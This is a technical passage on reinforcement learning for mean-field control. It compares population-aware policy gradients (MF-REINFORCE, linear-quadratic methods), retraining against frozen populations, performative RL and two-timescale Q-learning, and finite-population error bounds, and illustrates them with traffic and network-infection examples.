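Meunier and colleagues derive the gradient for models with finitely many states and a deadline after T steps. Let R be the total reward of a representative agent, and let ∇μ(t) be the sensitivity of the population, meaning the rate at which each share in μ(t) changes as θ changes. The gradient of the expected total reward is the sum of three terms:

- the REINFORCE term, E[ R × Σ ∇ log π(a(t) | x(t), μ(t); θ) ], where μ(t) stays fixed
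- the reward term, E[ Σ ∂r/∂μ × ∇μ(t) ]
- the transition term, E[ R × Σ (∂ log π/∂μ + ∂ log p/∂μ) × ∇μ(t) ]

The sums run over time steps. The reward term measures how the agent's rewards change because the population changes. The transition term measures how the population change affects the probabilities of the agent's actions and next states. If neither the model nor the policy depends on μ, only the REINFORCE term remains.

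In the two-road example, the ordinary policy gradient misses the effect of θ through the reward term. In the small computer network, only the transitions depend on μ, so the gradient misses the effect through the transition term instead. Suppose half the computers are infected and no healthy computer defends itself. If all healthy computers start defending themselves with a small probability d, the infected share after two steps falls by about 0.353d. If only one computer did this, its own risk of being infected after two steps would fall by 0.265d. The remaining 0.088d arises because the other computers are also less likely to be infected after the first step.

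This difference can reverse a decision. Suppose defence costs 0.65 per step instead of 0.2, while an infection still costs 1. Over these two steps, the gradient for a frozen population predicts that a small d changes the total reward by −0.038d, which would make no defence the better choice. The total reward actually changes by +0.05d, so a little defence is better than none.

### Why one agent's data are not enough

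Unlike the REINFORCE term, the other two contain derivatives of r and p with respect to μ. One agent's records contain no information about these derivatives because, without common noise, the agent experiences rewards and transitions only at the distributions in a single population flow, not at nearby ones.

Suppose half the drivers take road B, and a driver records that it costs 0.5. The records would be the same if B cost 0.5 regardless of traffic. In the original example, the derivative of the average cost is 0 at this split, so the drivers should continue as they are. If B always costs 0.5, the derivative is −0.5, so everyone should take B. No calculation based on these records alone can distinguish the two cases.

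The derivative of log π is less of a problem, because the planner knows the policy. But the formula multiplies this derivative by ∇μ(t), which depends on p.

### Which cost to credit to each choice

In a finite population, the number of drivers on B varies by chance, and this variation carries the missing information. Suppose N drivers each take B with probability θ, independently of one another, and let M be the share that ends up on B. The average cost is 1 − M + M². Since M has mean θ and variance θ(1 − θ)/N, the expected average cost is

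1 − θ + θ² + θ(1 − θ)/N

and its derivative is (2θ − 1)(1 − 1/N), the full gradient up to a term of order 1/N.

We can estimate this derivative by treating the N choices as one joint action, whose score is the sum of the drivers' scores. We multiply each driver's score by the average cost and add up the results. The expected value of this sum equals the derivative above, by the same argument as for a single agent.

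If we multiply each driver's score by that driver's own cost instead, and average over the drivers, we get a different answer. A driver on B has an expected cost of (1 + (N − 1)θ)/N, and a driver on A pays 1. The expected value of the estimate is the difference between them:

(1 + (N − 1)θ)/N − 1 = (θ − 1)(1 − 1/N)

This is the selfish gradient. It leaves out θ(1 − 1/N), the delay to others.

Crediting the average cost gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of the gradient. The scores of N drivers add up to a random number whose typical size is proportional to √N, and the estimate multiplies this number by the whole average cost. Subtracting a baseline from this cost, here its expected value, removes most of the noise. It doesn't change the expected estimate, because the scores have mean zero. The table shows the results for N = 100 and θ = 0.8, where the derivative of the cost is 0.594.

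| Cost credited to each choice | Expected estimate | Standard deviation for one simulated population |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's own cost | −0.198 | 0.28 |
| Average cost | 0.594 | 21 |
| Average cost minus baseline | 0.594 | 0.8 |

To reduce the standard deviation to 0.1, we would need about 44,000 simulated populations without the baseline and about 70 with it. In a larger population, the noise grows without the baseline but stays about the same with it. The estimate from the drivers' own costs becomes more precise as N grows, but it has the wrong sign, so following it would send more drivers to B.

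### MF-REINFORCE

In an infinite population, the share of drivers on B no longer varies by chance. Meunier and colleagues' MF-REINFORCE algorithm therefore adds artificial variation to the distribution a simulated agent faces.

The algorithm adds random numbers to the logits, the logarithms of the shares, because adding them directly to the shares could make some shares negative. Each logit changes by ε times Λ, an independent draw from the standard normal distribution. The algorithm then takes exponentials and divides them by their sum, which gives positive shares that add up to one. For example, with two equal shares, ε = 0.2 and draws of 1 and −1, the shares become 60% and 40%. On average, the perturbation shifts at most a fraction ε/2 of the population. The simulated agent then acts, earns rewards and changes state as if the perturbed distribution were the real one.

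This makes derivatives with respect to μ unnecessary. An action is a random draw whose probabilities depend on θ. The perturbed logits are also a random draw, and θ affects where that draw is centred. Given the drawn distribution, r and p no longer depend on θ, so the score method works for the population too. The score of the draw with respect to its centre is Λ/ε, and the gradient of the perturbed problem is

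E[ Σ ( ∇ log π(t) + (Λ(t)/ε) × ∇l(t) ) × G(t) ]

Here l(t) stands for the logits of the unperturbed distribution, ∇l(t) for their sensitivity to θ, and G(t) for the agent's total reward from step t onwards.

We can check this in the two-road example by perturbing the share directly. If a driver meets a share of θ + εΛ on road B, the average of cost times Λ/ε is θ × E[Λ²] = θ, the missing part of the gradient.

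The algorithm still has to find ∇l(t), the sensitivity of each share divided by the share itself. The share of agents in state x at time t equals the expected value of an artificial reward that is 1 if the agent is in x then and 0 otherwise. The algorithm can therefore estimate this share's sensitivity by the same method, using only the sensitivities at earlier times. The starting distribution doesn't depend on θ, so its sensitivity is zero, and the algorithm works forward from there. It then inserts these estimates into the formula above, averages over many simulated agents and moves θ in the resulting direction.

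The algorithm needs no formulas for r and p, but it does need a simulator that can place an agent in a population that differs from the one its policy produces. An operator who can only watch a running population can't do this, although Meunier and colleagues describe the algorithm as entirely model-free and write that observing trajectories is enough. The algorithm also needs μ(t), either from a population simulator or from a large number of simulated agents.

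### Bias, variance and the length of an episode

The choice of ε is a compromise between bias and noise. The perturbed problem differs from the real one, which causes a bias of order ε. But the algorithm divides by ε, so a small ε amplifies the noise.

Both errors get worse with longer episodes. If the transitions depend on μ, the bound on the bias grows exponentially with the number of steps T. The bound on the variance of the estimated sensitivities grows like ε^(−2T−4) as ε shrinks, because each estimate uses the earlier ones divided by ε. For T = 3, halving ε halves the leading term of the bias bound but multiplies the variance bound by about 1,000. For T = 50, it multiplies the variance bound by about 2 × 10³¹. These are worst-case bounds, and averaging over more trajectories reduces the variance, but no realistic number of trajectories could offset the increase at T = 50.

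### Three experiments

The first experiment uses the two-state problem of Gu and colleagues, shortened to two steps. REINFORCE alone would fail here because, like ordinary Q-learning, it would push everyone into state 1. The optimal probability of staying in state 1 is 0.25. After 5,000 training episodes, the average error in this probability over five runs was 0.0051 for ε = 0.2, 0.0104 for ε = 0.5, 0.0176 for ε = 1 and 0.0538 for ε = 2. A tenfold increase in ε raised the error about tenfold, which fits a bias of order ε. A larger ε made learning faster at first but led to worse final policies. The exponential growth of the bias doesn't occur in this problem because the transitions don't depend on μ.

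For the cybersecurity model, Meunier and colleagues trained on three-step episodes to limit the growth of the errors, then evaluated the policy over 50 steps. The population approached the distribution known from earlier work with Q-learning. A smaller ε made training slower and more erratic without producing a better policy.

The short training episodes limited the experiment less than their length suggests. With a discount factor of 0.5, the rewards within an episode carry about 94% of the weight of an infinite sum, and the best policy is the same at every step. In this model the best policy is also the selfish one, so REINFORCE alone could find it. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how much the additional terms help.

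The third experiment is a better test of them. Agents occupy ten positions in a ring and have five steps to form a target distribution. Each agent incurs a penalty of 0.01 for moving and a second penalty, identical for all agents, for the population's distance from the target. If the population distribution is held fixed, moving only adds to an agent's penalty, so REINFORCE alone would train every agent to stay put. The incentive to move comes entirely from the population's effect on the rewards.

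Training was faster and more stable with ε = 1 or 2 than with 0.5 or 0.75, although the final distributions for ε = 1 and ε = 2 differed. It also took a lot of computation. Training ran for 100,000 episodes, and each gradient estimate took about 125,000 simulated steps, calculated from Meunier and colleagues' formula for the number of samples.

### Linear-quadratic models and three kinds of access

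Linear-quadratic models are simple enough for a proof that policy gradients reach the planner's optimum. Carmona and Laurière consider policies of the form

a = −K (x − m) − L m

where m is the population's mean state, given the common shocks so far. K determines how strongly agents correct their own deviations from the mean, and L how strongly the population steers the mean itself. In one dimension, both are numbers.

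The total cost is the sum of a part that depends only on K and a part that depends only on L. K has no effect on the population's mean, because the deviations average to zero, so a gradient computed with the population held fixed is correct for K. The same gradient is zero for L. Carmona and Laurière's cost function penalises the distance of an agent's state and action from the population's means, and separately penalises the means themselves. A single agent can't change the means, and because the distance penalty is quadratic, a very small step away from them adds almost nothing to the cost.

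In the one-dimensional example, training starts at K = 0 and L = 0.1, while the optimal values are about K = 0.21 and L = 0.59. A learner that treats the population as fixed would find the right K but leave L at 0.1, and the cost would remain almost twice the optimum.

The full gradient, by contrast, is zero only at the optimum. Although the cost isn't a convex function of K and L, the squared length of the gradient is always at least a fixed multiple of the excess cost. Carmona and Laurière prove that with a small enough learning rate, each step of exact gradient descent removes at least a fixed fraction of the excess cost. The proof requires enough randomness in the starting states or the shocks, and a starting policy that keeps the system sufficiently stable.

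They compare three kinds of access to the model:

- With exact gradients, the learner knows all the coefficients.
- A mean-field simulator takes a policy and returns the total cost of one simulated agent in an infinite population, whose mean it calculates exactly.
- An N-agent simulator takes a policy and returns the average cost of N agents, who respond to their own actual mean.

With either simulator, the learner estimates the gradient by changing the policy itself. In one dimension, it adds ±τ at random to each of K and L, lets the whole population use the altered policy, and averages the cost times the change, divided by τ². Applied to θ on the two roads, this gives

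[C(θ + τ) − C(θ − τ)] / (2τ) = 2θ − 1

where C is the average cost. Nothing is missing, because all the drivers change their behaviour together. If only one of them did, the result would be θ − 1.

Carmona and Laurière prove that, with either simulator, the learner comes close to the optimum with high probability if each update uses enough samples. Halving the permitted error adds only a fixed number of updates, but each update then needs more samples and, with the N-agent simulator, twice as many agents. The table below shows how far the cost was above the optimum in their experiments, averaged over the last 200 of 800 updates and over 20 runs.

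| Simulator | One dimension | Two dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 agents | 0.217% | 0.078% |
| 100 agents | 0.060% | 0.032% |
| Mean-field | 0.062% | 0.034% |

The columns aren't directly comparable, since the two-dimensional experiment used 24 times as many samples per update. Even two agents were enough to learn a good policy for an infinite population, but these examples make that easy, because the best K and L are the same for every N from 2 upwards. Population size changes only the weights of the two parts of the cost. With two agents in the one-dimensional example, the part that depends on K has half its usual weight and the part that depends on L has one and a half times its usual weight, which is why K improved more slowly and L faster at first.

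The method also needs a lot of simulation. The one-dimensional experiment used 800,000 simulated runs to learn two numbers, and the two-dimensional one used 19 million to learn eight. One reason is that the gradient estimate has no baseline. In one dimension, with τ = 0.1 and a cost of about 0.93 near the optimum, a single sample typically contributes about 9 or −9 to the estimate, while the true gradient is close to zero.

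### Continuous time

In May 2026, Bayraktar and colleagues derived a continuous-time policy gradient that separates the same two effects. Their critic estimates V(x, μ), the value to an agent that starts in state x in a population μ. The gradient has one term for the representative agent and one for the population, and each term averages an advantage times a score. For the representative agent, the advantage of an action consists of its immediate reward and its effect on V through the agent's own state. For the population, the advantage is the effect on V through μ when other agents take that action. On the two roads, these terms correspond to θ − 1 and θ.

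Both advantages can be computed from V and its derivatives. An earlier approach obtained the gradient by solving a second equation, similar to the one for V. The new formula avoids this step, but the algorithm requires a known model.

Bayraktar and colleagues first tested it on a model of banks that borrow and lend. The model penalises each bank for deviating from the average and for the average's distance from zero. A selfish bank has no reason to steer the average, so this example tests the population term. The policy's two coefficients converged to the reference solution.

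In the other test, agents cross a plane to a target while avoiding crowds. We can't infer much about the population term from the learned policy, because the crowd penalty is at most 10, while the penalty for being away from the target starts at 8,000 and is still above 11 at a distance of 0.15.

Two months later, Cheng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Actor-Critic Learning for Extended Mean Field Control with Deterministic Policies*, presented a method that doesn't require a known model. It also allows rewards and dynamics to depend on the distribution of actions. Suppose traders sell an asset at speed a and receive a price of 1 − m, where m is the average speed. If selling quickly also costs a²/2, a trader's reward is

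a (1 − m) − a²/2

If the average selling speed m is held fixed, the derivative of a trader's earnings with respect to its own speed a is 1 − m − a. Including the effect of a change in m adds −a. When all traders sell at the same speed, the derivative with m fixed becomes 1 − 2a, so selfish traders choose a speed of 1/2. The full derivative is 1 − 3a, so a planner chooses 1/3, which earns each trader 0.167 instead of 0.125. The gradient formula of Cheng and colleagues includes both a term for the trader's own action and one for the distribution of actions.

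Cheng and colleagues use deterministic policies, because random exploration by all agents would change the distribution of actions and therefore the dynamics. This restriction would hurt performance in the two-room example, where agents in the same room have to randomise. It matters less in models with continuous states, where agents in slightly different states can take different actions. The algorithm explores by perturbing either the actions or the policy's parameters. Cheng and colleagues report that it learns efficiently and stably in a model of flocking and in one of traders who sell at the same time.

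To learn from individual trajectories, the algorithm fits a value function and an advantage function for single agents. The data don't determine these functions uniquely, but their averages over the population are unique, and the gradient depends only on those averages.

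## Retraining against a frozen population, and why the speed of learning matters

The obvious way to apply an ordinary learning algorithm to a large population is to retrain in rounds. We run the current policy, record the population flow, train one agent against that frozen flow, give the new policy to everyone and start again. Each round is an ordinary Markov decision process, so the usual guarantees hold within it, but they don't cover what happens from one round to the next.

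### Two outcomes

Suppose drivers choose between two identical roads, and the delay on each road equals the share of drivers who use it. At first, 60% are on road 1, so its delay is 0.6 and road 2's is 0.4. Training against this population yields the policy "always take road 2". Once everyone follows it, road 2 has a delay of 1 and road 1 has none, so the next round sends everyone back to road 1. This cycle repeats forever, with a delay of 1 for every driver in every round. An even split, which is both the equilibrium and the planner's optimum, would give each driver a delay of 1/2, but retraining never gets near it.

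In the earlier two-road example, road A always costs 1 and road B costs θ, the share of drivers who take it. Retraining settles after one round, because B is the best response for any θ below 1, so everyone takes it and stays there. The result is an equilibrium, as it is whenever retraining converges. Even if retraining starts at the planner's optimum, where the average cost is 3/4, it ends with every driver facing a cost of 1.

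The cycling on the identical roads comes from the abruptness of best responses. However small the difference in cost, it moves everyone.

### How to stop the cycling

Three common remedies make the response more gradual:

- In fictitious play, the agent trains against the average of all past populations. The final policy is also an average, in which each driver picks a road with the frequencies of the past rounds.
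- Mirror descent adds up the Q-values from all rounds. It chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(ηS), where S is the action's sum and η is a step size.
- Entropy regularisation gives agents a bonus for randomising. The best response to the latest population then chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/τ), where τ is the weight of the bonus.

The table shows the share of drivers on road 1 when the two roads are identical.

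| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retraining | 60% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Fictitious play, average so far | 60% | 30% | 53% | 40% | 52% | 46% |
| Mirror descent, η = 1 | 60% | 55% | 53% | 51% | 51% | 50% |
| Entropy regularisation, τ = 1 | 60% | 45% | 52% | 49% | 51% | 50% |

Mirror descent and entropy regularisation can still cycle if the response is too strong. To prevent this in the example, mirror descent needs a step size η below 4, and entropy regularisation needs a temperature τ above 1/2. With η = 8, the share on road 1 ends up alternating between 98% and 2%.

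The usual convergence proofs for fictitious play and mirror descent require the game to be monotone, which roughly means that crowding makes a place less attractive. If the reward depends on the state x and the population, the condition is

Σ (μ(x) − μ′(x)) (r(x, μ) − r(x, μ′)) ≤ 0

for any two distributions μ and μ′. On the identical roads, the left-hand side is minus the sum of the squared differences in shares, so the condition holds. These proofs also assume that the population doesn't affect the transitions, which excludes the computer network.

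Cardaliaguet and Hadikhanloo introduced fictitious play to mean-field games in 2017, for games whose equilibrium conditions come from optimising a single function. They assumed exact best responses, but in practice a learning algorithm finds only approximate ones. Élie and colleagues later studied how these approximation errors accumulate.

If people like company instead, so that the reward is the share of others in the same place, the game isn't monotone. Retraining then sends everyone to whichever place was fuller, and they stay there, so the starting population determines the equilibrium. In some other games, even averaging doesn't lead to convergence. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley described a two-player game in which fictitious play goes round in ever longer cycles.

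The standard proofs for entropy regularisation require one full round of training and adjustment to be a contraction, meaning that it brings any two populations closer together. A large enough τ can ensure this, but it also changes the solution. In the earlier two-road example, τ = 1 leaves about 60% of drivers on B, at an average travel cost of 0.76. This is close to the planner's 0.75 only because randomising pulls the population towards an even split, which happens to be the planner's optimum in this example.

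All three methods are designed to find an equilibrium, so they find the planner's optimum only if the two coincide. The earlier toll of θ on road B makes them coincide. With the toll, plain retraining cycles between the two roads, because B's delay plus toll is 2θ, which makes B better than A when θ is below 1/2 and worse when it is above. Fictitious play and mirror descent approach the planner's even split, and the share on B follows the same numbers as in the table. But setting the toll requires knowing the delay that each driver causes.

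### Stable and optimal policies

The same problem arises outside mean-field theory. A bank sets interest rates based on predicted defaults, and those rates affect who defaults. *Performative Prediction* (2020) studies predictions that change what they predict, and treats repeated retraining as the natural way for such a system to settle. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the idea to policies. Deploying a policy π changes the environment's rewards and transitions, and the learner then retrains in the changed environment.

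A policy is performatively stable if it is the best policy in the environment it creates. It is performatively optimal if no other policy would do better when each is judged in the environment it creates itself. If the environment reacts through a population that adopts the policy, a stable policy is an equilibrium of the mean-field game, and an optimal policy is the planner's optimum.

*Performative Prediction* shows that retraining converges if the data react weakly enough to the model, relative to the curvature of the loss. For example, suppose the traders from the previous section face a price of 1 − κm, where m is the average selling speed, and selling at speed a costs an additional a²/2. The best response is a = 1 − κm, so each round of retraining multiplies the deviation from equilibrium by −κ. Retraining therefore converges for κ below 1, cycles for κ = 1, and produces growing swings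 for κ above 1. This matches the paper's threshold, which is tight.

Retraining falls short of the optimum even when it converges. For κ = 0.5, it converges to a speed of 2/3 and earns each trader 0.22, whereas a planner would choose 1/2 and earn each trader 0.25.

Reinforcement learning lacks the curvature that helps in this example, because the expected total reward is linear in the occupancy measure d(x, a), the discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state x. A tiny change in the environment can therefore switch the best policy completely, as on the identical roads. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* adds curvature by subtracting (λ/2) Σ d(x, a)² from the total reward.

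The main theorem is that retraining on this modified objective converges to a stable point if the environment is not too sensitive to the policy. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) gives the number of rounds needed to come within δ of that point as

2 ln(2 / (δ(1 − γ))) / (1 − S^(5/2) ε / (λ(1 − γ)⁴))

where S is the number of states and ε measures the environment's sensitivity. The bound applies only if the denominator is positive. For four states and γ = 0.9, λ must therefore exceed 320,000 ε. With λ at twice that value, about 30 rounds are enough for δ = 0.01. So convergence is fast when the theorem applies, but it applies only to environments that hardly react or to objectives with a heavy penalty.

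The 2024 paper also covers environments that adjust gradually, as a real population might, and finds a comparable condition. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) extends the theorem to a standard model of problems with very many states. It also treats learning from a finite set of trajectories, provided the data cover the relevant behaviour well enough, and mentions multi-agent systems as an application.

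None of these results reaches the optimal policy. According to *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), all earlier work in the field aimed at stable policies, which can be suboptimal. The paper argues that retraining does not fully use how the environment depends on the policy, and proposes a method that converges to the optimal policy. Mean-field control has an advantage here because the environment reacts only through μ, and a population simulator can predict μ before a policy is deployed.

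### Updating the policy and the population together

Retraining waits for one process to finish before starting the other. Angiuli, Fouque and Laurière (2021), in *Unified Reinforcement Q-Learning for Mean Field Game and Control Problems*, instead update a Q-table and an estimate of μ in every step, at different rates:

μ ← μ + ρ_μ [ Φ(μ, h) − μ ]

Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + ρ_Q [ r(x, a, μ) + γ Σ p(x′ | x, a, μ) max Q(x′, a′) − Q(x, a) ]

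Here h is the decision rule that takes the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

If ρ_μ is much smaller than ρ_Q, the population hardly moves while the Q-table adapts to it. The policy is then always close to a best response, and μ drifts towards the population that this policy produces. This is a gradual form of retraining towards an equilibrium. If ρ_μ is much larger, μ adapts almost at once to any change in the policy, so the Q-table is updated while the population responds to it, as in a planner's problem.

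The practical version doesn't calculate Φ. It follows a single agent and moves μ slightly towards the state the agent is in. In the long run, the share of time one agent spends in a state approximates the share of the population there. Angiuli and colleagues therefore write that the method needs no population simulator. However, the environment must still accept a population distribution as input, because it computes the agent's reward and next state from the estimated μ. An agent in a real population would face the real distribution instead of the estimate.

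### Why a table of local states can work here

Earlier, Q(x, a) failed because one action in one state can have different values in different populations. Angiuli and colleagues avoid this problem by changing the objective. In their formulation, rewards and transitions depend on the long-run distribution μ^π that a policy π produces, from the first step onwards. The total reward is the expected value of

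r(x(0), a(0), μ^π) + γ r(x(1), a(1), μ^π) + γ² r(x(2), a(2), μ^π) + …

Each policy now comes with a single population that stays constant over time, so the policy needs neither μ nor time as an input.

This saves a great deal of memory but leaves out how the population reaches μ^π. That transition was the entire problem in the two-room example, where the planner had to move 30% of the population once and then leave everyone in place. Angiuli and colleagues expect the best time-dependent policy to approach the long-run one as time passes, and they confirm this in a linear-quadratic model.

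### The modified Q-function

The two updates stop only when both brackets are zero. The first bracket is zero if the policy reproduces μ, and the second if the policy is a best response to μ. Together, these conditions define an equilibrium, whatever the ratio of the two rates, so speed alone doesn't turn a game into a control problem.

For control, Angiuli and colleagues therefore use a modified Q-function. Let π̃ be the policy that takes action a in state x and follows π in all other states. The modified Q-function is

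Q(x, a) = r(x, a, μ^π̃) + E[ γ r(x(1), a(1), μ^π) + γ² r(x(2), a(2), μ^π) + … ]

An ordinary Q-value measures what happens if one agent takes action a in state x. The modified Q-value evaluates the first step as if all agents in x always took a. It satisfies a Bellman equation in which the first reward and transition use μ^π̃ for the optimal π.

Angiuli, Fouque and colleagues (2023) test this on a two-state example in *Convergence of Multiscale Reinforcement Q-Learning Algorithms for Mean Field Game and Control*. In each step, an agent chooses to stay or move, and the opposite happens with probability 0.01. The agent's cost is 5 times the share of the population in state 0, plus 1 if the agent is in state 1. A single agent can't change that share, so selfish agents go to state 0. In equilibrium, 99% of them are there and the average cost is 4.96 per step. A planner sends everyone to state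 1, which lowers the average cost to 1.04.

Suppose the planner's policy is in place and γ = 0.5. The table shows the total cost of taking an action once and then returning to this policy, alongside the corresponding modified Q-value, written as a cost.

| State and action | Population frozen | Modified Q-function |
|---|---|---|
| State 0, stay | 0.60 | 3.05 |
| State 0, move | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| State 1, stay | 2.09 | 2.09 |
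| State 1, move | 1.60 | 4.05 |

Both of the planner's choices look like mistakes when the population is frozen. But if all agents in state 0 stayed there, half the population would eventually be in state 0, and the common penalty would rise from 0.05 to 2.5. When the modified Q-function includes this increase, both choices are better than the alternatives.

### Two experiments

The 2021 experiment uses a linear-quadratic model in which agents control their speed along a line. Each agent's cost increases with its distance from a target at 0.6 and from 1.5 times the population's mean position m. Every agent also incurs a cost of 5m². The mean is 0.8 in equilibrium and about 0.05 at the planner's optimum. Excluding the cost of individual deviations from the mean, which is the same in both cases, each agent's cost per unit of time is 3.26 in equilibrium and 0.16 at the optimum.

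Angiuli and colleagues divided the line into 41 positions and allowed 21 speeds, so the Q-table had 861 entries. They ran 80,000 episodes of 2,000 steps each. The learning rate for a table entry was 1/(1 + n)^ω, where n is the number of visits to that entry. The rate for μ had the same form, with n as the number of episodes. The algorithm learned the equilibrium with exponents of 0.55 for Q and 0.85 for μ, and came close to the planner's optimum with 0.65 for Q and 0.15 for μ.

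The second result is surprising because the algorithm kept a single estimate of μ instead of the separate distributions μ^π̃ that the modified Q-function requires. The high learning rate may explain it. The algorithm adds the agent's current state to μ before computing the cost, and at the end of the control run that state still made up 18% of the estimate. The agent's choices therefore affected the mean used in its own cost, which wouldn't happen in a large population. An exponent of 0.15 also violates the usual condition that the squares of the learning rates have a finite sum. The estimated mean kept fluctuating, and some of the reported results are averages over the last 10,000 episodes.

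The 2023 version corrects this by keeping a separate distribution for every pair of state x and action a. Each comes from its own simulated agent, which always takes action a in state x. In the linear-quadratic model, this would require 861 distributions instead of one.

In the two-state example, the corrected algorithm reached the right distribution in both cases, this time with exponents that satisfy the conditions. After 100,000 steps of the control version, the four entries were 3.11, 1.11, 2.10 and 4.06, all close to the modified values in the table. The distributions were also accurate for many other combinations of exponents between 0.55 and 0.95. This is good evidence that the correction works, but in this example the population affects only the costs and the optimal policy is very simple.

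### What the convergence proofs require

Angiuli and colleagues prove convergence for both versions, first with exact updates and then with samples from simulated agents. The ratio of the slower learning rate to the faster one must tend to zero, and μ must be updated more slowly than the Q-table for the game and faster for control. The proofs use a smoothed policy, which changes continuously with the Q-table. The smoothing error shrinks exponentially as the policy approaches a strict choice of the best action.

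The model must also give every action some chance of leading to every state, and the population's influence on the transitions must be less than the smallest of these probabilities times the number of states. In the two-state example, this limit is only 0.02. The small computer network fails the first requirement, because a healthy computer that defends itself can't become infected in that step.

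Even then, the proofs assume that the slower of the two processes converges to the same point wherever it starts. Heavy smoothing can guarantee this, but it also makes the policy less accurate, which is the same trade-off as with the entropy bonus.

An, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Why does the two-timescale Q-learning converge to different mean field solutions?*, cover constant learning rates of any ratio and give explicit rates of convergence. They point out that there can be several resting points and that the ratio can determine which one the algorithm reaches. Their example is a pair of equations with two stable resting points. The process reaches one when the rate for μ is 0.001 and the rate for Q is 1, and the other when the rates are swapped. But these equations don't come from a game or a control problem. With a single μ, all the resting points of the actual algorithm are equilibria.

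Their theorem also requires the transition probabilities to change continuously with the Q-table. This is hard to satisfy because the policy always takes the best action, so it jumps from one action to another when two Q-values cross. With finitely many actions, the condition can therefore hold only if the choice of action does not affect the transitions. The smoothing used by Angiuli and colleagues avoids this problem.

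For control, Angiuli and colleagues further assume that one policy is optimal from every starting state. This may not hold under the long-run objective. Suppose the penalty in the two-state example is 1.5 times the share in state 0 instead of 5 times, and γ = 0.9. For an agent that starts in state 1, the planner's earlier policy has a cost of 10.1, compared with 16.7 if everyone always stays. For an agent that starts in state 0, the costs are 9.1 and 8.3, so always staying is better.

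The algorithm needs a third learning rate when many large groups compete with each other and members cooperate within each group. Angiuli, Fouque and colleagues (2024) prove convergence for this case in *Analysis of Multiscale Reinforcement Q-Learning Algorithms for Mean Field Control Games*. The control part again needs several distributions.

### Problems that need randomised choices

The 2023 proof for control also assumes that the optimal policy is deterministic, with a single best action in each state. This excludes problems in which agents in the same state have to take different actions.

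The restriction comes from the modified Q-function, which compares only cases where all agents in a state take the same action. Each agent's cost is 1 whether everyone takes road A or everyone takes road B, so the two actions have the same value. A smoothed policy then chooses each road with probability 1/2, which happens to be optimal. If road B costs θ¹⁰ instead of θ, the two values are still equal and the smoothed policy still splits agents evenly, but the average cost is 0.50 instead of the planner's 0.28.

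## From an infinite population back to a finite one

Most of the methods so far look for the best policy in an infinite population, where the randomness in individual agents' outcomes averages out. A real population has a finite number of agents, N, so some randomness remains. How much this matters depends on N, how strongly the agents react to the population, and how far ahead the planner looks.

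### Why large populations are predictable

Suppose the small computer network has 100 computers, half of them infected, and none defends itself. In the next step, each infected computer stays infected with probability 0.8, and each healthy one becomes infected with probability 0.5. The infected share is then 0.65 on average and, because the draws are independent, its standard deviation is 4.5 percentage points. With 10,000 computers, the standard deviation falls to 0.45 points.

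After this step, the computers are no longer quite independent. If the infected share happens to be 0.70 instead of 0.65, every healthy computer faces a higher risk in the next step. But the computers affect each other only through this share, which hardly varies. For two healthy computers, the correlation between catching the infection in the second step is about 0.009 in a population of 100 and about 0.00009 in a population of 10,000. Near-independence in one step therefore leads to near-independence in the next, which is the propagation of chaos that Kac found in gases. Common noise prevents this, and Carmona and Laurière note that it can keep agents correlated even in an infinite population.

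Deviations also carry over from one step to the next and can shrink or grow. If the infected share is 0.70 instead of 0.65, the share at the next step is about 0.77 instead of 0.75, so the gap falls by more than half. In a very small outbreak, however, each step multiplies a gap by 1.8, and a general bound has to allow for the worst case.

### The 1/√N bound

Gu and colleagues compare N agents with an infinite population that starts from the same distribution and follows the same policy. Let δ(t) be the expected distance between the two distributions after t steps, measured as the sum of the absolute differences in shares. Then δ(0) = 0.

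Each step adds a sampling error of at most c/√N, because N agents draw only a finite number of random actions and next states. The constant c grows with the square roots of the numbers of states and actions. Each step also passes on the existing deviation, multiplied by at most

F = (2L_P + 1)(1 + L_Π)

Here L_Π measures how strongly the policy reacts to μ. If the distribution shifts by a distance d, the action probabilities in each state shift by at most L_Π d. In the same way, L_P measures how strongly the transition probabilities react to the distribution of states and to the distribution of actions, which is why it counts twice. Together, these effects give

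δ(t+1) ≤ F δ(t) + c/√N

and by induction

δ(t) ≤ (1 + F + … + F^(t−1)) c/√N

For a fixed number of steps, the deviation therefore shrinks like 1/√N. But if F is 3, the bracket is 29,524 after ten steps, and N must grow ninefold with each additional step to keep the bound constant.

Discounting reduces the effect of later deviations by weighting a deviation at time t by γ^t, but the discounted sum of the bounds is finite only if γF < 1. In that case, for every policy whose Lipschitz constant in μ is at most L_Π, the average discounted reward of N agents differs from that of an infinite population by at most C/√N. The best of these policies for an infinite population therefore gives N agents an average discounted reward within 2C/√N of the highest any of them achieves.

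If L_P and L_Π are both 0.5, then F = 2 × 1.5 = 3 and γ must be below 1/3. The first step then carries more than two thirds of the total weight, so the planner hardly looks ahead. With γ = 0.9, F must be below 1.11. Even if the transitions don't depend on μ, this means a shift of 10 percentage points in the population can change an action's probability by no more than about one point.

The two-room example violates this condition for γ = 0.9, although its transitions don't depend on μ. Near an even split, one more percentage point in the fuller room raises each occupant's probability of moving by about two points. This makes L_Π equal to 2 and F equal to 3. Yet this strong reaction is what corrects errors. If 80 out of 100 agents start in room 0, the first step leaves an imbalance of typically 4.3 percentage points, the next step reduces it to about 1.8, and the agents continue until exactly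 50 are in each room. The bound treats every reaction as if it amplified errors, so a system that violates the condition can still behave well. (The congestion experiment also violated it, and the infinite-population policy still did best for more than 40 senders.)

### A weaker condition

Bayraktar and Kara show that if costs and transition probabilities change at most in proportion to the change in μ, the optimal policy for an infinite population becomes nearly optimal for N agents as N grows, for every γ below 1. This result doesn't establish how large N has to be.

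Their error bound of order 1/√N requires γK < 1, where K is the sum of two constants. One measures how strongly the transitions react to μ, like L_P. The other, which is at most 1, measures how much an agent's current state can affect its next one. If the first is 0.5 and the second is 1, γ must be below 2/3 instead of 1/3. The difference is partly because their model does not depend on the distribution of actions. In the small computer network, K is 1.8, so γ must be below about 0.56.

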